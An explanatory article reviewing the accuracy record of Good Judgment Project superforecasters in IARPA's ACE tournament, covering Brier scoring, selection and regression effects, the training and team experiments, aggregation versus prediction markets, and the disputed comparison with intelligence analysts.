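# How accurate superforecasters were in the Good Judgment Project, and what that record shows

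## The ACE tournament, how forecasts were scored, and who won

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) was a research team that asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led it. From 2011 to 2015, GJP took part in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. GJP won the programme's main tournament. Its leaders called roughly the best 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters", and most later claims about the project concern how accurate they were compared with other volunteers, rival teams or professional analysts.

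### What IARPA asked for

IARPA put out its call for bids in June 2010, although *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) presents the tournament as a response to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report, which urged the agencies to track how accurate their analysts' probabilities were. The call, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), started from the problem that many events that matter to national security leave too little data for a statistical model, so somebody has to judge. Earlier research had found that the average of many independent judgments usually beats a single expert or a committee. Two simple methods had proved very hard to improve on, the equally weighted average and the prediction market, where people trade contracts on an event and the price serves as its probability. IARPA wanted methods that would beat both,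 and it ruled out cash prizes for accuracy.

Five teams took part. The project's papers call them university groups, but IARPA's programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, lists the lead contractors as Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs and the University of California, Berkeley. GJP held its contract through the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team built its own website and ran its own contest on the same questions. IARPA expected the teams to keep their volunteers separate. Under the call, government testers would also recruit a control group and take the unweighted average of its forecasts. Each team's target was an error 20% lower than the control group's in the first year, 35% lower in the second, 50% lower in the third and more than 50% lower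 in the fourth. Continued funding depended on performance.

The questions covered elections, wars, leaders, treaties and prices. Two examples were whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether Brent crude would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. Most questions had a yes or no answer, but some had three to five possible outcomes or were conditional on another event happening first. Eighty-five questions closed in the first year and 114 in the second. These stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418. By the end of the fourth year the total had passed 500. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, says that IARPA picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded events that seemed almost certain or very unlikely.

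### How the scoring worked

IARPA and GJP both used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Each outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The scorer subtracts that number from the probability the forecaster gave, squares the result, and adds up the squares for all the possible outcomes. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, take the case of someone who gives an event a 90% chance, and so gives 10% to its not happening:

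- if the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
- if it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and an answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is smallest when q equals p.

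The scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. GJP's best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. GJP's trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A penalty of 1.44 equals the combined score of seventy-two correct forecasts made at 90%.

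Forecasters could change their forecasts at any time, so GJP scored the forecast in place on each day a question was open, averaged those daily scores, and then averaged across questions. Someone who reached the right answer in the first week therefore scored better than someone who reached it in the last.

Many later studies count only one of the two squares on a yes-or-no question, which halves every score. Scores then run from 0 to 1, and the 90% forecast gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), a chapter by the project's leaders on all four years, mixes the two scales. It shows both squares for a 60% forecast that came true but gives their sum as 0.16, when it is 0.32. Percentage differences between scores are the same on either scale, because halving both scores doesn't change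 their ratio.

Raw averages can also mislead because GJP's volunteers chose which questions to answer, and a person who stuck to easy ones would look skilled. The project's analysts therefore standardised the scores. For each question, they calculated how many standard deviations a person's Brier score was above or below the average, then averaged these distances across the questions that person answered. A standardised score of −0.5 means half a standard deviation better than the average for the same questions. These scores compare volunteers with each other but don't measure how close their forecasts came to the truth.

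Mellers and colleagues also split the Brier score into three parts. Sort N forecasts into groups that state the same probability. Group k holds nₖ forecasts, all stating fₖ, and a share ōₖ of its events happened, while ō is the share that happened overall. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen, and a perfect score on this term is zero. The second term is resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. The formula subtracts resolution, so higher values are better. The last term, variability, depends only on the events being forecast. For example, rain is harder to forecast in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

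Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 40% every time has perfect calibration and no resolution, and scores 0.24. Another says 70% for one half of the events and 10% for the other half, and is right about both frequencies. The calibration is just as good, but the resolution is 0.09, so the score falls to 0.15. (The formula as written gives the 0-to-1 version of the score. On GJP's scale these results double, to 0.48 and 0.30.)

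### The volunteers and the top 2%

GJP recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. About 76% were US citizens, 83% were men, and 64% had postgraduate training. Their average age was 36. They were well above the general population in intelligence and political knowledge, so any comparison with GJP's ordinary volunteers is a comparison with able and interested people. IARPA had asked for a group like this because it wanted study populations that resembled its own analysts.

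The pay was small and did not depend on accuracy. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, plus $100 for returning. Forecasters competed with one another on leader boards.

GJP began its first year with 2,246 people and randomly assigned them to twelve conditions. The conditions combined three training options (none, scenario or probability) with four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. At the end of the year, GJP put the five best performers from each condition, sixty people, into five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, and GJP repeated the selection each year.

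Sixty out of 2,246 is 2.7%, so "the top 2%" is a round figure. Every condition supplied five people, so a place was easier to win in a weak condition than in a strong one, and the sixty were not simply the sixty best scorers. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, has since extended the title of superforecaster to forecasters it accredits itself.

### The margin of victory

When GJP's leaders say that it beat somebody by 60%, they appear to mean that its Brier score was 60% lower, as Kokotajlo inferred from their published tables. This does not mean that it was right 60% more often. A forecaster who always gave 55% to whatever turned out to happen would score about 0.40, and one who always gave it 72% would score about 0.16. Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, cutting that gap by 37%, from 45 points to 28, lowers the score by 60%.

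The IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein made the same conversion for ACE as a whole in *HFC Proposers' Day* (2016), translating its Brier score of about 0.15 into an average probability of 72% for events that happened and 28% for events that did not. The 72% is not a hit rate either, since a forecaster who says 92% every time and is right 92% of the time gets nearly the same score. The margin also depends on how predictable the questions are. Adding 0.10 of unavoidable error to both scores in the earlier example reduces the 60% lead to 48%, even though neither side's skill has changed.

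Tetlock, as quoted by Kokotajlo, says GJP beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA's targets for those years were 20% and 35%. GJP achieved the 60% margin before it had any superforecasters, because it chose them from that year's results. For the programme as a whole, Goldstein says only that GJP beat benchmark methods by more than 50%, which he calls the largest improvement in the literature on judgmental forecasting.

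Sources differ on who was in the control group. Tetlock refers to the "official" one, which under IARPA's plan consisted of outsiders recruited by the government. But *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports the same 60% margin over forecasters "randomly assigned to a working-alone, no-training condition", which describes GJP's own volunteers. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) plots two control pools for the first year and describes the one from outside GJP as "less good (or less involved)" than GJP's own. The 60% probably refers to the official group, because IARPA set its targets relative to that group. If so, part of the margin reflects keener volunteers rather than GJP's methods.

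The same caution applies to the rival teams, because each had recruited its own people. Tetlock and colleagues put GJP's lead over those teams at 40%, and they attribute roughly a tenth of its forecasters' advantage to finding and keeping better forecasters. Elsewhere, Tetlock gives a range of 30% to 70% for the lead. The comparison covers only two years, because IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports. Mellers and colleagues write that GJP won in each of the four years, but the last two wins cannot have been over those teams.

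Good Judgment Inc advertises a slightly different range, 35% to 72%, and has been inconsistent about who achieved it. The company's account of the second year, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, attributes it to the simple median of the superforecasters' forecasts. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, attribute it in a post to Good Judgment as a whole. They also admit there that the company's website described a related comparison imprecisely.

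The version with the median is better because it specifies the year and the statistic. The executives mention the range in passing and tie it to a four-year project, although the rivals lasted only two years. The choice makes little practical difference, because the company adds that the median was "virtually indistinguishable" from the output of GJP's best algorithm, which drew on 1,200 other forecasters as well as the superforecasters. About the same range should therefore hold for GJP's best combined forecast in that year. But 35% to 72% is not the lead of a typical superforecaster, since the median of sixty people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the sixty. The journal article that the company cites for the win, by Mellers and colleagues, doesn't settle the size of the lead either, because it compares GJP's own conditions with one another and reports no scores for the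 other teams. The peer-reviewed figure for the lead over the rivals is the 40% in *Forecasting Tournaments*, which applies to GJP's best algorithms.

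## How much better individual superforecasters were, and why

In the second year of the tournament, GJP's sixty superforecasters had Brier scores roughly a third to a half lower than those of trained volunteers in ordinary teams. In their 2014 article, Mellers and colleagues give average scores for forecasts from a question's first week, its middle two weeks and its last week, counting only questions that stayed open for at least a month:

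| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These scores use the 0-to-2 scale. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 on the questions of the first two years. Superforecasters did about as well in a question's first week as untrained individuals did in its last. On a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' first-week lead over trained teams is the difference between always giving 65% and always giving 55% to the outcome that happened. In the last week it is the difference between 81% and 72%. Over all four years, according to Tetlock (quoted by Kokotajlo), superforecasters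 looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

The averages in the table don't adjust for which questions people chose to answer. Superforecasters also beat every other group by a wide margin on standardised scores, which do adjust for this. Mellers and colleagues published that result as a bar chart without giving the numbers.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts on 140 yes-or-no questions that both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters had answered, using the forecasts in force 30 days before each question was resolved. Superforecasters scored 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, an error about 43% lower than that of trained ordinary teams (0.14) and about 58% lower than that of untrained individuals (0.19).

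Superforecasters beat trained teams on both calibration and resolution, but every group in the second year, including superforecasters, was somewhat overconfident. Forecasts of 100% were the least reliable. Across GJP's volunteers, they came true only about 70% of the time when made early in a question's life, and about 90% when made near the end.

### Whether the lead lasted

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters kept their lead two years in a row. Any group picked for high scores in one year has usually had some luck as well as skill. Luck doesn't carry over, so the group's average should fall back the next year, an effect known as regression to the mean. If accuracy were all luck, the superforecasters would have become ordinary in their second year. According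 to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by pure chance.

Kokotajlo also mentions "some regression to the mean", and his figures suggest the same. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, so people who were two standard deviations better than average in one year would typically be about 1.3 better in the next. The superforecasters as a group did not decline like this, but they joined elite teams just as their second year began, and any accuracy they gained from those teams could have hidden the regression. The results rule out pure luck, but they don't show that a place in the top 2% was a precise measure of skill.

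Ordinary volunteers provide a cleaner test, because nobody moved them into elite teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both years, excluding superforecasters. They identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered only about 15 each. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart. People who did well on one region, answer format or length of question also tended to do well on the others.

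### What accurate forecasters had in common

GJP tested its volunteers before each season. They did well: on three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, they averaged 2.10 correct, against 2.18 for students at MIT. Mellers and colleagues then compared the test results, and the way people worked, with standardised Brier scores. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that more of the trait went with greater accuracy:

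- number of forecasts per question (updating): −0.49
- working in a team: −0.30
- time spent before making a forecast: −0.30
- intelligence: −0.22
- political knowledge: −0.22
- training in probability: −0.17
- actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own view: −0.10

All seven predictors together had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, accounting for about 41% of the variation between people. Working habits (updating and time spent) predicted accuracy better, at 0.54, than intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness did together, at 0.31. The correlation between accuracy and a test of abstract reasoning also weakened during the tournament, from −0.22 on the first fifty questions to −0.10 on the last fifty, perhaps because practice made up for some differences in ability. The evidence for open-mindedness is weak. When the project's researchers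 later analysed all four years, neither open-mindedness nor grit predicted accuracy.

People who updated their forecasts more often scored better, but they seem to have gained mainly by keeping their forecasts current. GJP scored forecasts daily, so someone who revised a forecast as news arrived would do better than an equally perceptive person who answered once and left. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations stayed strong. Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does, but Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that figure and found none.

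### The experiments on training and teams

GJP randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, so it could test directly whether either made them more accurate, which correlations like these can't show.

The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the season. The probability module taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. A second module taught them to imagine a wider range of scenarios. Both improved accuracy in the first year. GJP later merged the two and added material on political science, but kept the course under an hour.

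Probability training improved accuracy modestly every year. Among people who had answered more than thirty questions, those with the training had Brier scores 10% lower than untrained controls in the first year, 12% lower in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Each year's trained and control groups had roughly 100 to 200 people each.

It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, GJP asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo points out that only the tag for comparing an event with a class of similar past events was associated with significantly better forecasts. The forecasters chose their own tags, so this is at best weak evidence that making such comparisons improved their forecasts.

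Teams made a bigger difference. They had up to 25 members in the first year and up to 15 in the second, who shared news and argued over forecasts on a website. Among untrained people in the second year, those in teams scored 17% lower (lower is better) than those working alone in a question's first week and 38% lower in its last. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts did better than those who couldn't see them, but worse than teams. Part of the team effect may come from training, since GJP also taught team members how to criticise one another constructively and insist on good evidence.

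The benefits of training and teamwork did not simply add up. In the second year, trained teams had a clear lead over untrained teams only in the middle of a question, and no advantage in its first or last week. Untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else.

### How much the elite teams added

The case that elite teams improved their members' forecasting is weaker, because GJP chose the members for their past accuracy and had no randomly assigned control group of equally good forecasters who were not put in elite teams. The members also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions in the year, against 61. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* adds that they were more likely to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Some of their lead over ordinary teams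 must therefore reflect effort, but being in an elite team may have inspired some of that effort.

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) partly gets around the problem by using a regression discontinuity design. GJP invited people whose first-year scores fell above a cut-off. People just above and just below it had almost the same scores, and chance largely decided which side they fell on. If the two groups' second-year scores differ sharply at the cut-off, the invitation is the likely cause.

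An invitation to an elite team improved second-year accuracy by 0.265 on the standardised scale (standard error 0.035), compared with about 0.15 for probability training in the same year. Horowitz and colleagues counted everyone who received an invitation, including people who turned it down, so that keen volunteers who accepted would not inflate the result. The estimate therefore probably understates the effect on those who joined.

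The estimate applies to people near the cut-off, and it combines the effects of everything that came with the invitation. Elite members got a flattering title, hard-working colleagues and the probability training, which some of those who narrowly missed the cut-off had not had. We can't tell from this design which of these mattered, but the result makes it hard to argue that the elite teams did well only because GJP had filled them with good forecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created", and the jump at the cut-off is the best evidence that they were partly created.

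### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues asked what superforecasters did better once they were in those teams. Their model divides forecasting error into three sources, which they explain with a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster has to give the probability of two heads:

- A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale.
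- One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This is information, and it lowers the expected score to 0.125.
- One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. This is bias, a consistent error in one direction, and it raises the score to 0.20.
- One who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but at random. This is noise, and it raises the score to 0.25.

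For real events, the model imagines adding up all the signals, past and future, that bear on an event. Call the total Z*, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster sees only some of the signals, may misread them, and arrives at an estimate Z. Then:

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean knowing the outcome. The researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so positive bias means overestimating the chance of change. About one event in five brought a change.

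Thirty days before questions resolved, superforecasters had more information than trained teams of ordinary forecasters (0.60 against 0.44) and less than half the noise (0.28 against 0.65). The ordinary teams overestimated the chance of change (a bias of 0.22), while superforecasters slightly underestimated it (−0.09).

To estimate how much each difference contributed to the superforecasters' lead, Satopää and colleagues replaced the ordinary teams' values for noise, bias and information with the superforecasters' values, one at a time, and measured how far the expected Brier score fell. The size of each fall depends on the order of the replacements, so they averaged over all six possible orders. Lower noise reduced the ordinary teams' expected score by 16.9%, lower bias by 10.0% and better information by 6.4%. Noise therefore accounts for about 51% of the lead, bias for 30% and information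 for 19%. The three reductions add up to 33%, less than the gap of about 43% in the actual scores, so the model doesn't account for all of the superforecasters' advantage.

The paper also gives a rounder split of 50%, 25% and 25%, but those figures are estimates of how much of a comparison group's error would disappear if its forecasters had no noise, no bias and perfect information.

The share attributed to lower bias is the least certain. Under the model, there is only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, but it is almost certain that they had less noise and more information. In the last ten days or so before a question was resolved, superforecasters were more biased than trained teams because they underestimated the chance of a late surprise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters pushed their forecasts towards zero to climb the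 leader board.

They conclude that superforecasters owed their success more to discipline than to unusually sharp readings of the news. But the model counts overconfidence as noise, so part of the 51% may be what most people would call a bias. GJP also picked superforecasters for consistently good scores, which an erratic forecaster could hardly achieve, so their low noise is partly a result of how they were selected.

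The same analysis found that, among people working alone, nearly all the gain from training came from lower noise. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later account by the project's researchers, says they had expected training to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates.

### The dispute over question choice and timing

GJP's volunteers could look skilled by picking easy questions or by waiting until the outcome was nearly settled. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the project's first two years to separate ability from the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their pattern of answers. In the models that fitted best, the effects of training and teams on ability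 mostly disappeared, shrank or, in some cases, reversed.

There are signs in the original results that the interventions changed people's choices. In the first year, trained people attempted fewer questions than untrained people, and teams attempted fewer than individuals. Standardised scores correct for the difficulty of a question but not for answering it late. Mellers and colleagues had tested for timing in 2014 by adding the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question to their analysis. Training and teams still had significant effects in both years. The later reanalysis also modelled the choice of questions, which that check did not cover.

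Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are themselves skills that accurate forecasters need. Random assignment supports part of this reply, because it means that training and teams did cause the better scores, even if they did so by changing which questions people chose and when they forecast. The reanalysis also has a weakness, because people made these choices after GJP had assigned them to groups. Trained and untrained people who made the same choices may differ in other ways, so comparing them loses some of the protection of random assignment.

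The reply is less convincing for anyone who wants to use the forecasts. An intelligence agency needs answers to its own questions by its own deadlines. A forecaster who scores well by skipping hard questions or waiting until the answer is obvious doesn't help with that. For this purpose, Hauenstein and colleagues measure the right thing, even if their adjustment is imperfect.

They extend the criticism to superforecasters, whom they could tell apart from other people by traits linked to strategic answering. This makes it harder to say which abilities made superforecasters successful, but it is unlikely to explain their whole lead. Superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions in a year when 114 closed, which left little room for picking easy ones. They were well ahead in the first week, before late information could help. They also led when Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts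 for the same questions on the same day. That comparison still favours people who update often, because it uses each person's most recent forecast, and an ordinary volunteer's might have been weeks old.

Mellers has proposed settling the argument through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by researchers who disagree. Everyone would forecast every question within the same period, and the researchers would again vary training and teamwork. If training and teamwork still helped, question choice and timing could not be the cause. No results appear to have been published yet. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists the study as a funded research proposal and gives no results.

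## Comparisons of crowds: pooled forecasts, prediction markets and intelligence analysts

IARPA judged the ACE teams by their combined predictions, so GJP had to turn hundreds of forecasts on each question into one probability. A simple average wastes information because it gives a careless guess from two months ago as much weight as a good forecaster's update from this morning.

### How GJP combined forecasts

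Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the method that GJP had settled on by its fourth year. It had three steps:

1. Drop old forecasts. For ordinary teams, GJP kept roughly the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question.
2. Give more weight to people with good records. The most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Frequent updating, time spent on the website and high scores on the entry tests also raised a person's weight, but these mattered less.
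3. Extremize the result, which means pushing it away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%.

GJP's analysts set the strength of each step using data from earlier years, so they could not tune it to the current year's questions. The formula for the last step is:

extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the pooled probability and a sets the strength of the push. When a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. When a is 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the event then happens, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.05. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.98 to 1.43. The possible loss is much bigger than the possible gain, so the push improves the average score only if events the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

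In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron and colleagues explain why a crowd's average forecast tends to be too close to 50%. The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this problem.

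The second reason affects the median too. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and so sensibly stays closer to 50%, but the group knows more than any one member. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each learns a different, independent fact that alone justifies 70%. Their average is 70%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get 84%, which is what the formula gives when a is 2. But if both people had learned the same fact, the right answer would still be 70%, and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

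This probably explains why superforecaster teams gained less from extremizing. They shared news and arguments with one another, so their evidence overlapped more, and their forecasts contained less random error. GJP set a at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. These values turn a pooled forecast of 70% into 78% and 75%, respectively. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that aggregation algorithms have not, in general, significantly improved superforecasters' accuracy.

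### Prediction polls against prediction markets

A prediction market needs no such formula, because trading combines people's forecasts into a price. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports a randomised GJP experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two years, either by trading in a market or by giving probabilities in a prediction poll, alone or in teams. In both years, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Once GJP applied its three steps to the polls, however, the team polls beat the market, and their lead was largest in the early stages of long questions. The experiment left out superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

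People in the polls and the market had worked in different ways, so in the third year GJP also compared the two methods using the same people. It randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market and asked them to state their own probability each time they placed an order. GJP could then compare the market price with the pooled beliefs of the very people who had set it. On 113 yes-or-no questions, the scores on the 0-to-2 scale were:

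| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by forecasters' records | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and favouring people with good records. Extremizing, the best-known part of GJP's method, accounted for only about a tenth of it. The final score was about 7% better than the market's, a difference that could be due to chance. But averaging the pooled beliefs with the market price gave a significantly better forecast than the price alone, so the traders had information that the price did not reflect.

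These early comparisons may also have slightly understated the accuracy of prediction markets. GJP's first market matched buyers directly with sellers, which works badly when few people are trading. In the third year, GJP randomly assigned other volunteers to a market with an automated trader that was always ready to buy or sell. Atanasov and colleagues found that this second design was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

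GJP used the better design in its fourth year, when it finally had enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of team polls. Atanasov and colleagues scored the four crowds on the same 136 questions:

| Crowd | Market | Team polls, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Superforecaster crowds were more accurate than ordinary crowds by a statistically significant margin, even though each had fewer than 140 members and each ordinary crowd had more than 400. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. A simple average of the superforecasters' polls beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary teams by 15%, so selecting better forecasters improved accuracy more than using a better algorithm did. The algorithm also seems to have helped the superforecasters, since the figures imply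 that it lowered their score by about a further 10%.

The superforecasters' lead in the polls was 23%, much smaller than the lead of about 43% that individual superforecasters had over members of trained teams. The two figures come from different questions, but pooling should narrow the gap because it cancels out random error, and having less random error was the biggest part of individual superforecasters' advantage. The fourth-year scores fit this explanation, since the two sets of polls were almost equally well calibrated and the superforecasters led through better resolution. Anyone who can already pool several hundred ordinary forecasters well therefore gains less from switching to superforecasters than one would expect from the individual scores.

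### The claim about intelligence analysts

The most famous statistic about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts, who could read classified information, by 30%. It became public on 1 November 2013 in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a column by David Ignatius in the *Washington Post*. Ignatius gave no data but cited an unnamed participant in the project, writing that the top forecasters "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts".

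People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. Ignatius cannot have used the final version, because it compares forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth of them had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that he may have seen results from the previous year, but they don't know.

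Goldstein and colleagues compared GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched on a classified network in 2010. Users traded with points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market before its funding ran out in 2020. The agencies barely used the results. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

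On the 139 questions, the ICPM had a Brier score of 0.23 and GJP's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. A forecaster would get roughly those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 66% and 73%, respectively. The lead was large, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, explains why it was not a lead of superforecasters over analysts.

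GJP's figure came from "All Surveys Logit", an algorithm that pooled forecasts from both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin's review at first mistakenly described the winners as superforecasters. They corrected it after a reader, Tim Oliver, objected and Good Judgment Inc confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

Goldstein and colleagues also chose this algorithm after seeing the results, because it was the most accurate of about twenty. Choosing a method this way exaggerates its lead, but probably not by much here, since several of GJP's other methods scored within 2% of it.

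The method of combining forecasts matters more. The analysts traded in a prediction market, the ICPM, while GJP combined its forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. GJP's own prediction market did only about as well as the ICPM, and a simple average of its forecasts did notably worse. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a follow-up by Leech and Yagudin for the think tank IFP, put GJP's lead over the analysts in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

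They suspect that the analysts would have closed much of the gap if someone had pooled their forecasts in the same way. That may overstate the algorithm's effect. The 10% appears to refer to GJP's market. If so, that market scored about 0.21, and the algorithm's 0.15 was more than a quarter lower. Yet in GJP's own tests with ordinary forecasters, similar algorithms beat markets by only 6% or 7%. The polls in Goldstein's comparison included superforecasters working in teams, which GJP's market lacked that year. These teams probably account for part of the difference, although nobody has measured how much.

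Oliver pointed to other explanations that Goldstein and colleagues had raised. GJP paid its volunteers a little for taking part, and analysts may have overvalued secret information because it was secret.

Good Judgment Inc has since accepted that the famous version of the claim lacks direct evidence. In their 2022 statement, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the company has no data comparing the accuracy of individual superforecasters with that of individual analysts, or a market of superforecasters with the ICPM. Their indirect argument is that All Surveys Logit beat the ICPM in the third year and was statistically tied with the superforecasters' own market in the fourth, which suggests that a superforecaster market would have beaten the ICPM. This is weak evidence, because the two comparisons used different questions and a failure to find a difference doesn't show that two methods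 are equally good.

Stated carefully, the claim is that GJP's best method beat a market of intelligence staff by about a third. Kokotajlo quotes a similar statement from the project, that GJP outperformed "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25% or 30%. Atanasov and colleagues, who include Mellers and Tetlock, repeated the looser claim in 2024, after it had been corrected, again citing Goldstein's paper as showing that superforecasters in teams were more accurate than analysts with classified access.

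### Whether the ICPM represented expert analysts

Even the careful version is weak evidence about expert analysts unless the ICPM's users were forecasting in their own fields. They volunteered for the market, chose their own questions and decided when to trade, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could bet on the rouble. Only several hundred of the market's thousands of users traded often. These frequent traders may have been better forecasters than their colleagues, since people who enjoy working with probabilities would be more likely to join, but they had no special knowledge of many of the questions.

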